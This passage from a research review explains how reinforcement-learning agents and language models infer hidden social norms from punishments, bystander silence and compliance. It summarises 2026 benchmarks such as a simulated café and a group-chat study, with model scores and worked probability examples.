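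One reason is that the ban applied to everyone, so a newcomer could learn it from five others. The duties applied to particular roles. A young cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one older cleaner.

The other reason is the way agents chose which norms to follow. In this test, each agent drew a new set of norms at random every ten steps, with likelier norms drawn more often, instead of waiting for a norm's probability to reach 0.95. Suppose a cleaner is 80% sure of its duty and needs 30 steps to reach the river and clean it. It has to draw the duty three times in a row, which happens only 51% of the time. Otherwise, it leaves to pick apples, and the other agents see the duty being neglected and become less sure that it exists. A ban doesn't have this problem, because not picking an apple takes no sustained effort.

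These results are poor evidence that duties are generally harder to learn than bans. A duty that applied to everyone and took one step to fulfil might have spread about as well as the ban. But many duties in human societies do belong to particular roles and take time to fulfil, so newcomers probably have fewer chances to see them performed.

### Learning from a public record of punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that use reinforcement learning. The agents try things out and gradually do more of whatever brings rewards. They can't see each other's goals or how the others make decisions, but they can all see every punishment.

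Each agent has a classifier that learns from this public record to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproves of. Norms emerged in groups of these agents, and the researchers examined when this helped the group as a whole.

The design can strengthen a weak pattern of punishment, even when the punished behaviour is harmless. If agents happen to punish picking green apples slightly more often than picking red ones, the classifiers start to mark picking green apples as disapproved. The agents then punish it more, which adds examples to the record the classifiers learn from.

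In a sense, the agents create the norm by trying to learn it. That fits Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm, which is based on sanctions. Under that definition, Oldenburg and Tan's orchard contains no norms.

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their learner's 300 steps with the millions that reinforcement learning can require. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their learner started with a list of possible norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard works.

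### Silly rules

When three of Oldenburg and Tan's agents started without any norms, each tried out possible norms at random, saw the others apparently doing the same, and became more confident in those norms. They converged on shared rules, but many were what researchers call "silly", meaning that following them makes no direct difference to anyone's welfare. One was a rule against moving while facing east, which appears to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs.

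The agents kept such rules because they disliked breaking any norm they believed in, useful or not. The researchers expect that agents that chose more strategically which norms to follow would end up with more useful ones.

However, silly rules may help keep a whole system of norms stable because of what people learn from them, an idea for which Oldenburg and Tan cite a 2018 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

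Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether people in a town still enforce their rules. The newcomer will rarely see how they respond to theft, because thieves avoid witnesses. But if the town also has a rule against wearing hats indoors, somebody probably breaks it every day. Suppose bystanders correct half of the hat-wearers in a town that enforces its rules and a tenth in a town that has stopped enforcing them. A newcomer who starts out 50% sure that the town enforces its rules should be 99% sure after seeing three hat-wearers corrected. If bystanders ignore all three instead, the newcomer should be only 15% sure.

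This works only if people who enforce the hat rule also enforce the rule against theft. People in a town might enforce the hat rule strictly but be too afraid of thieves to confront them.

Because some norms are silly rules, a learner also can't safely dismiss a candidate norm just because it looks pointless. If Oldenburg and Tan had removed every useless norm from the list, their learner would have made fewer mistakes in the orchard, but it could never have learned a pointless norm such as taking off its hat.

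### What an unpunished violation means to each learner

The designs differ most in what they do when an agent breaks a possible norm and nobody reacts.

| Design | Effect of one unpunished violation |
|---|---|
| Savarimuthu and colleagues, bans | None, but the learner deletes the norm if punishments stop |
| The same group's method for duties | Counts as an example of good behaviour |
| Cranefield and colleagues | Counts against the norm twice, for the violation and for the silence |
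| Oldenburg and Tan | Counts against the norm once, for the violation |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Counts as an example of approved behaviour |

Only Cranefield and colleagues' method explicitly allows for bystanders who miss a violation or see it and do nothing. An obvious improvement would be to have the learner estimate how often this happens.

Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a litter ban exists. If it does, the learner considers it equally likely that bystanders react to 98% of violations or to 13%. The learner then sees seven people litter and a bystander object to one of them. If we count only the reactions, its estimate that the ban exists rises to 75%. One objection in seven would be surprising if there were no ban, and the learner attributes the six silences mostly to bystanders' reluctance to speak up. A learner who was certain that bystanders would react to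 98% of violations if there were a ban would conclude that there was almost certainly no ban.

If the learner allows for the possibility that nobody ever enforces a norm, no amount of silence from bystanders can show that the norm doesn't exist. The learner would then have to rely on what people do when following the norm is against their interests, which is the evidence Oldenburg and Tan's agents use.

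Cranefield and colleagues also suggest considering who does the punishing. An observer could give less weight to punishments from an agent that keeps punishing others who usually behave well.

Oldenburg and Tan's framework could include reluctant bystanders in another way. The last of their 68 candidate norms is a metanorm, a duty to sanction anyone who breaks a norm. Bystanders who held it would have to weigh the trouble of speaking up against their duty to do so. The update rule for apples would then also apply to silence.

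Suppose that breaking the metanorm lowers a bystander's utility by 1. If correcting someone also lowers it by 1, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.68 and a correction has a ratio of 1.86. If correcting someone lowers it by 3, perhaps because the offender is large and angry, the ratios are 0.92 for silence and 2.5 for a correction. The learner would therefore discount the silence of frightened bystanders without needing a separate rule, as long as it could detect what they had to fear.

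## How well language models learn norms from other agents' reactions

The programs in the previous section depend on choices that a programmer made in advance, such as which norms are possible or how often bystanders react. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, doesn't need these choices to be specified. Its training text includes many descriptions of people reprimanding each other, so it could in principle infer the rule from events in a cafeteria and write it down in plain English.

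That training also makes language models hard to test. If a model answers that people should return their trays, the answer may come from the scolding or from its training data. The most informative experiments therefore use silly rules that are unlikely to appear in that data.

### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) puts a language model into a small simulated café as a newcomer. The café is a grid with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Whenever an agent breaks it, a red X that the others can see appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, as many as it earns for the whole errand.

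The 50 norms fall into four families. Some restrict where agents may go (everyone must leave by the left door) or how they may move (only on even-numbered turns). Others prescribe the shape of a queue or divide things up between groups (agents in orange shirts use one door and agents in green shirts another).

The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm. At each step it writes down what it believes the norm is and how confident it is. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see others get an X. The researchers then freeze the final belief and give the model six new errands under the same norm, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a library. Taking the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means finishing both parts of the errand without violating the norm.

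The program, not a bystander, gives an X for every violation and for nothing else. The newcomer therefore doesn't have to work out whether someone who objects is fussy or someone who stays silent is shy. In that respect, the café is much easier to interpret than a real one.

A missing X is therefore as reliable as an X, and often just as useful. Suppose an observer is considering two possible rules for each of the café's three doors (left, bottom and right): everyone must leave by that door, or nobody may. An agent leaves by the right door and gets an X. Three rules would explain this: everyone must use the left door, everyone must use the bottom door, or nobody may use the right door. Another agent then leaves by the bottom door without an X, so the left door can't be compulsory. When somebody leaves by the left door without an X, the bottom door can't be compulsory either, and only the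 ban on the right door remains. An observer who paid attention only to the Xs could keep watching indefinitely and still have three rules to choose from.

### How often the models succeeded

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in unfamiliar places | Errand completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
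| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The last column gives half credit for finishing one part of the errand. The three leading models had little trouble with the errands themselves, since they could nearly always find their way around. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not working out the norm, rather than from trouble obeying it. Its joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm.

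The models struggled with different kinds of norms. Opus 5 succeeded on 66.7% of the café errands with queueing norms and GPT-5.6 Sol on 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about dividing things between agents (48.5% against 30.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a norm about how to move. Each model had only one learning run per norm, so the 11-point overall gap between the top two could be partly luck.

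The 88.0% human score doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5, because it counts only the best performance on each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, each of whom tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The score seems to mean that for 22 of the 25 norms, at least one person succeeded. The average person's score could then be anywhere from 22%, if only one of the four succeeded each time, to 88%, if all four did. The score does show that the tasks are solvable, as the researchers intended.

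Ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse than the leading models. The researchers trained a separate program on each norm for a million steps, and the better of two designs reached 12.7% in the café. Without penalties, such programs completed almost every errand but usually broke the norm on the way, and with penalties they stood still for more than half of their steps.

### Ignoring silence that was fully reliable

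To see what the models learned from, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written belief by how well it matched the real norm. Human raters agreed with 70% of a sample of 300 scores. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking norms and getting Xs.

A model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent get an X, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. By contrast, most of the human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own experience.

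These models learned much less when somebody else received an X than when they received one themselves. This fits poorly with an idea important to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), that a sanction teaches everyone who sees it.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. The map is only 11 squares by 15, so this rule would have kept nearly everybody from moving. From then until step 96, other agents made 173 moves that the supposed rule forbade, and none of them got an X. Despite this evidence, the model kept its belief until it received an X itself.

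A single such move was enough to refute the rule. If the rule had existed, the move would certainly have brought an X, so the absence of an X had a likelihood ratio of zero and reduced the odds that the rule existed to zero, whatever they were before.

The model may not have inferred that enforcement was perfect, but it should have lowered its odds for the rule even if it assumed much weaker enforcement. Suppose it assumed that agents get an X for only 13% of violations, the share of witnesses who spoke up in Brauer and Chekroun's field experiments. Each silence would then multiply the odds by 0.87, and 173 independent silences would divide them by about 29 billion. Even if it assumed an X for only 1% of violations, the odds should have fallen by a factor of nearly six.

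The model seems not to have used the bystander's silence in the café as evidence at all. Caution about an ambiguous silence doesn't explain this mistake, because none of the usual reasons for discounting silence applied.

Part of the difference between first-hand and second-hand evidence may come from how the researchers presented the evidence to the model. In their description of the prompts, an X on the newcomer is also stated in words, while an X on another agent seems to appear only in the picture. The model's memory holds the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps with sanctions, and records whether the newcomer got an X. A model would learn less from others, even if it reasoned well, if it had to spot a small red mark in an image and no longer had that mark in memory ten steps later.

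The memory limit can't fully explain the 173 moves, though. There were about three per step, so the last ten steps would have contained roughly 30 counterexamples at any time. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with every agent's Xs written in the same words.

### How false rules survive

Even successful models ended up with many false beliefs. When the researchers split the final beliefs into separate rules, 43% of Opus 5's rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only restated the instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid.

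Oldenburg and Tan's learner also adopted many false norms, partly because it updated each candidate separately. The language models may have a different problem. An agent that obeys a false ban can't learn from its own experience that breaking it is harmless. It has to learn this from other agents who break the ban and get no X, and the models made almost no use of that evidence. An agent's own experience can therefore correct a rule that is too lax much more easily than one that is too strict.

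Extra rules are often harmless, which is presumably why Opus 5 could still succeed more than half the time. They matter when they make an errand slower or impossible. For example, a care home robot that wrongly believed it must not enter a room with a resident in it would be of little use, even though it followed all the real norms.

### Training a small model to do better

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, meaning they trained it further on a particular task. They used 33 norms for training and 17 for testing. Before fine-tuning, the model's joint success on the test norms was 0.0%.

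Some versions practised picking the right norm from a list, some choosing a permitted move, and some judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. The best version practised both choosing and judging moves, and succeeded on 13.7% of errands. This is apparently seven of 51, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%.

Training the model only to judge violations raised its accuracy at judging from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success stayed at zero. So a model can learn to recognize other agents' violations from a record of past behaviour without being able to use this skill when it joins a community. After every kind of training, the model's beliefs barely changed when it observed others. A larger model might respond better to the same training, but nobody seems to have tried this.

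### When the sanction is a missing reply

*Reading the Room*, published in October 2026, uses silence as a punishment, whereas in the café silence means that an agent has done nothing wrong. A newcomer joins two other models that are discussing difficult exam questions. If its message follows the group's hidden norm, the others share their answers and reasoning; otherwise they send back only "No response."

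The 48 norms are again arbitrary, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in a message, keeping it under 30 words or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches the others talk at first and mostly takes part later. It has a reason to learn because the others' answers improve its own.

A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers then added a "normative module", a second model that edits each message to fit the group's norm before the newcomer sends it. This helped considerably, but how much depended on the norm and the editing model. Messages edited by Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editor, followed the norm 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for each of two weaker models.

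Some of the failures had little to do with learning the group's norms. The models included a check mark in 79% of the messages that required one, but used the word "true" exactly twice in only 6% of the messages that required it. Language models can be poor at counting words in their own output, so a model may break the second norm even after learning it.

### Copying habits along with the norm

The researchers then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a lightning bolt, while one member also routinely added a star and the word "side". An ideal newcomer would adopt only the lightning bolt.

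The models copied the habits too, and those that followed the norm best generally copied the most. In one case, the module correctly identified the lightning bolt as the norm but wrote that messages must also include a star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, it missed the real norm, a star, and chose "velmish" instead.

This doesn't look like an obvious mistake at first, because a message with both a lightning bolt and a star is equally likely to get a reply whether the group requires the lightning bolt, the star or both. A newcomer who leaves out the star and still gets a reply learns at once that the star isn't necessary, but one who always includes both will always get a reply and never find out. Copying everything is a fairly sensible policy when an extra star does no harm and a missing lightning bolt ends the conversation.

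The Direct Edit module tells the model to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so a model that copies a star is following its instructions. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are fairer tests. The Contrastive module compares conversations that went well with ones in which the newcomer got no answer, and the Theory of Mind module tries to infer what each member believes the norm is. Both reduced the copying somewhat but didn't stop it.

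The researchers tested whether the models would become more selective if copying used up limited space. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening every answer with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied a sonnet would have little room left for the norm or the answer.

Most combinations of module and model got much worse at both the questions and the norm, rather than dropping the habits. Gemma 4 31B lost more than half of its performance on each, with every module. This test is better evidence of a real failure than the earlier one, because copying everything was no longer sensible.

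### Children copy more selectively

Children often copy actions that serve no purpose, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this "over-imitation." According to the research that *Reading the Room* reviews, children do this partly because they take the pointless action to be a norm, but they copy less when copying has a downside for them. For the second finding, the paper cites a 2016 study of preschoolers by Keupp and colleagues.

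The children in Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello's experiment protested less when the adult had seemed to make up the action on the spot. Children infer too many norms, as the models do, but they adjust to cues about whether a norm is likely.

The comparison is only suggestive because the children and the models did different tasks. A child who skips a useless action saves effort immediately, while a model has to plan a message within a word limit, which is a separate skill that models may lack. A fairer comparison would give children and models the same puzzle, with the same visible penalty for each unnecessary step.

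### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to resist distraction

Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar test. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the main norm. It did worse on the other two, which both forbid a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the other agents' pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

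The two results seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. *Reading the Room* counts every copied habit as over-imitation, even if the message also follows the norm. Joint success in the café requires only that the newcomer finish its errand and obey the real norm, so a newcomer that paused after every move for no reason could still score 100%.

The models also differ in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol is a leading commercial model, while the newcomer in the debate was the small Gemma 3 4B, and the main comparisons of copying also used models of at most 31 billion parameters. GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered the eight café norms, so the test measures how well it resists distraction on norms it handles best and doesn't show how it would cope with a norm it found difficult.

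The type of signal probably matters as well. An X in the café appears on one agent after one move, so it has only a few possible explanations. A missing reply in the debate follows a whole message, and the offence could be a word, the length, the punctuation or something left out. A bystander's frown at a departing diner is ambiguous in the same way. To separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the model, someone would have to run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, or Gemma 4 31B in the café, and count copied habits in both settings.

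### Norms in group chats

Two other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the strongest models can learn from other people's compliance when the norms are more ordinary. Both use invented group chats with rules such as keeping answers short or responding to bad news with dark humour.

In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), when the model broke the norm, other members of the chat objected openly, mocked it, changed the subject or ignored it, depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, changed its tone or otherwise backed down in 84.3% of the episodes in which it was sanctioned, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. Four open models did so in 58% to 72%. Across models, open objections worked better than mockery (80.4% against 61.4%), perhaps because the models took some of the mockery for friendly joking.

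A model can back down without understanding the norm, since an apology is a safe response to almost any complaint. A second, more relevant measure is whether models that had seen more demonstrations of the norm by other members before their first breach committed fewer breaches afterward. The two commercial models did (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24), but the open models showed no such pattern. However, the number of demonstrations was not assigned at random. A model that was already doing well would commit its first breach later, after more demonstrations, and might also commit fewer breaches after that.

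In about half of the scenarios, one member broke the norm and others sanctioned that member before the model first acted. This is almost exactly the traveller's situation in the cafeteria. The main results don't separate these scenarios from the rest, so they don't show how much the models learned from watching.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests models without sanctions. The model reads a chat in which everybody follows the norm and then writes the next message. The researchers discarded scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model had followed the norm without seeing any demonstrations. With no special instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 scenarios, the best result of eight models. When the prompt mentioned that a local norm might be relevant, Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 hardly improved,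 and one open model got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, so its own score may be slightly inflated.

These models learned a lot from compliant behaviour once a hint prompted them to look for a norm. In the café, the models had to write down a belief about the norm at every step, so the lack of a hint can't explain why they learned so little from compliance there. More likely, chat norms are easier to learn because they resemble conventions that people have written about, and because the model can read the whole conversation at once. The café results don't show that language models can't learn from behaviour that nobody objects to.

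### Whom models expect to react

An observer who knows who usually reacts to a violation can judge how much to infer from a bystander's silence. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, September 2026) compared the reactions that people and language models expect. The researchers asked 871 Americans how strangers, acquaintances, and close friends and family would feel and behave in response to 450 everyday violations, such as a coworker taking credit for somebody else's work.

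| | Close friends and family | Acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the person, verbally or physically | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Participants expected strangers to feel more anger, contempt and disgust than friends and family would (65% of reported emotions, compared with 47%), but to do less about it. A stranger who stays silent may therefore still strongly disapprove. Other responses include gossip and avoiding the person, which a passing observer would usually miss.

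If we treat the second row as the probability of a correction when a norm exists, and assume that 2% of people would object without one, a close friend's silence lowers the estimated probability that the norm exists from 0.43 to 0.33, while a stranger's lowers it only to 0.41. These figures probably still overstate how informative silence is because, as the researchers acknowledge, people tend to overestimate how often anyone will react.

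The six models in the study predicted more sanctions than people did, especially gossip. When asked what observers *should* do, the models switched to recommending verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) and one open model more often predicted that strangers would do nothing, so they had learned some of the effect of closeness.

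Rai and colleagues worry that a person who asks such a model how others will react could come to see their community as harsher than it is. A model that has to learn norms itself could also be misled. If it expects 30% of strangers to object to a violation when only 8% would, one silence should lower its estimate of the probability that the norm exists from 0.43 to 0.35, instead of to 0.41, and after several silences it could dismiss a norm that exists. The models in the café study made the opposite mistake and ignored silence that they should have treated as evidence. Since the two studies tested different models, we can't tell whether the same model would make both mistakes.

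### Newer models and real people

None of these results cover the newest models. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have tested how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 learn norms from reactions.

| Test | Published in 2026 | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Jacniacki and Bilski | May | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Winiarek and colleagues | June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
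| Rai and colleagues | September | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus |
| *Reading the Room* | October | Claude Sonnet (without a module), Gemma 4 31B |
| Li and colleagues | November | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The scores could change quickly. In the chat test without sanctions, the hint about a local norm raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.5 percentage points and that of Claude Fable 5, from the same company, by 34.2. A newer model might do much better in the café than Opus 5 did. A higher score alone wouldn't show that the model had learned to use other agents' silence, so researchers would have to repeat the analysis of what changed its beliefs.

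Most tests that use real or realistic scenes don't measure whether models learn norms from bystanders' reactions. *VideoNorms* (2025) has models judge from speech, faces and gestures whether people in American and Chinese video clips are following a cultural norm. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether simulated robots follow unspoken norms they can infer from the scene. A model can do well on either test by recognizing norms it already knows.

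The scenarios in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) are the closest match to Tan and Ong's stories. They cover both prohibitions and duties, and vary whether a bystander ignores a violation, gently advises the offender or scolds them. In one version, a bystander also sanctions the others for staying silent. But the norms include not littering and knocking on doors, so a model could name the right norm before anybody reacts.

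No published test seems to have put a language model among real people who share an unfamiliar norm and measured what it learned from their reactions to one another. Such a test would be much harder than the café test, where every violation brought a visible X.
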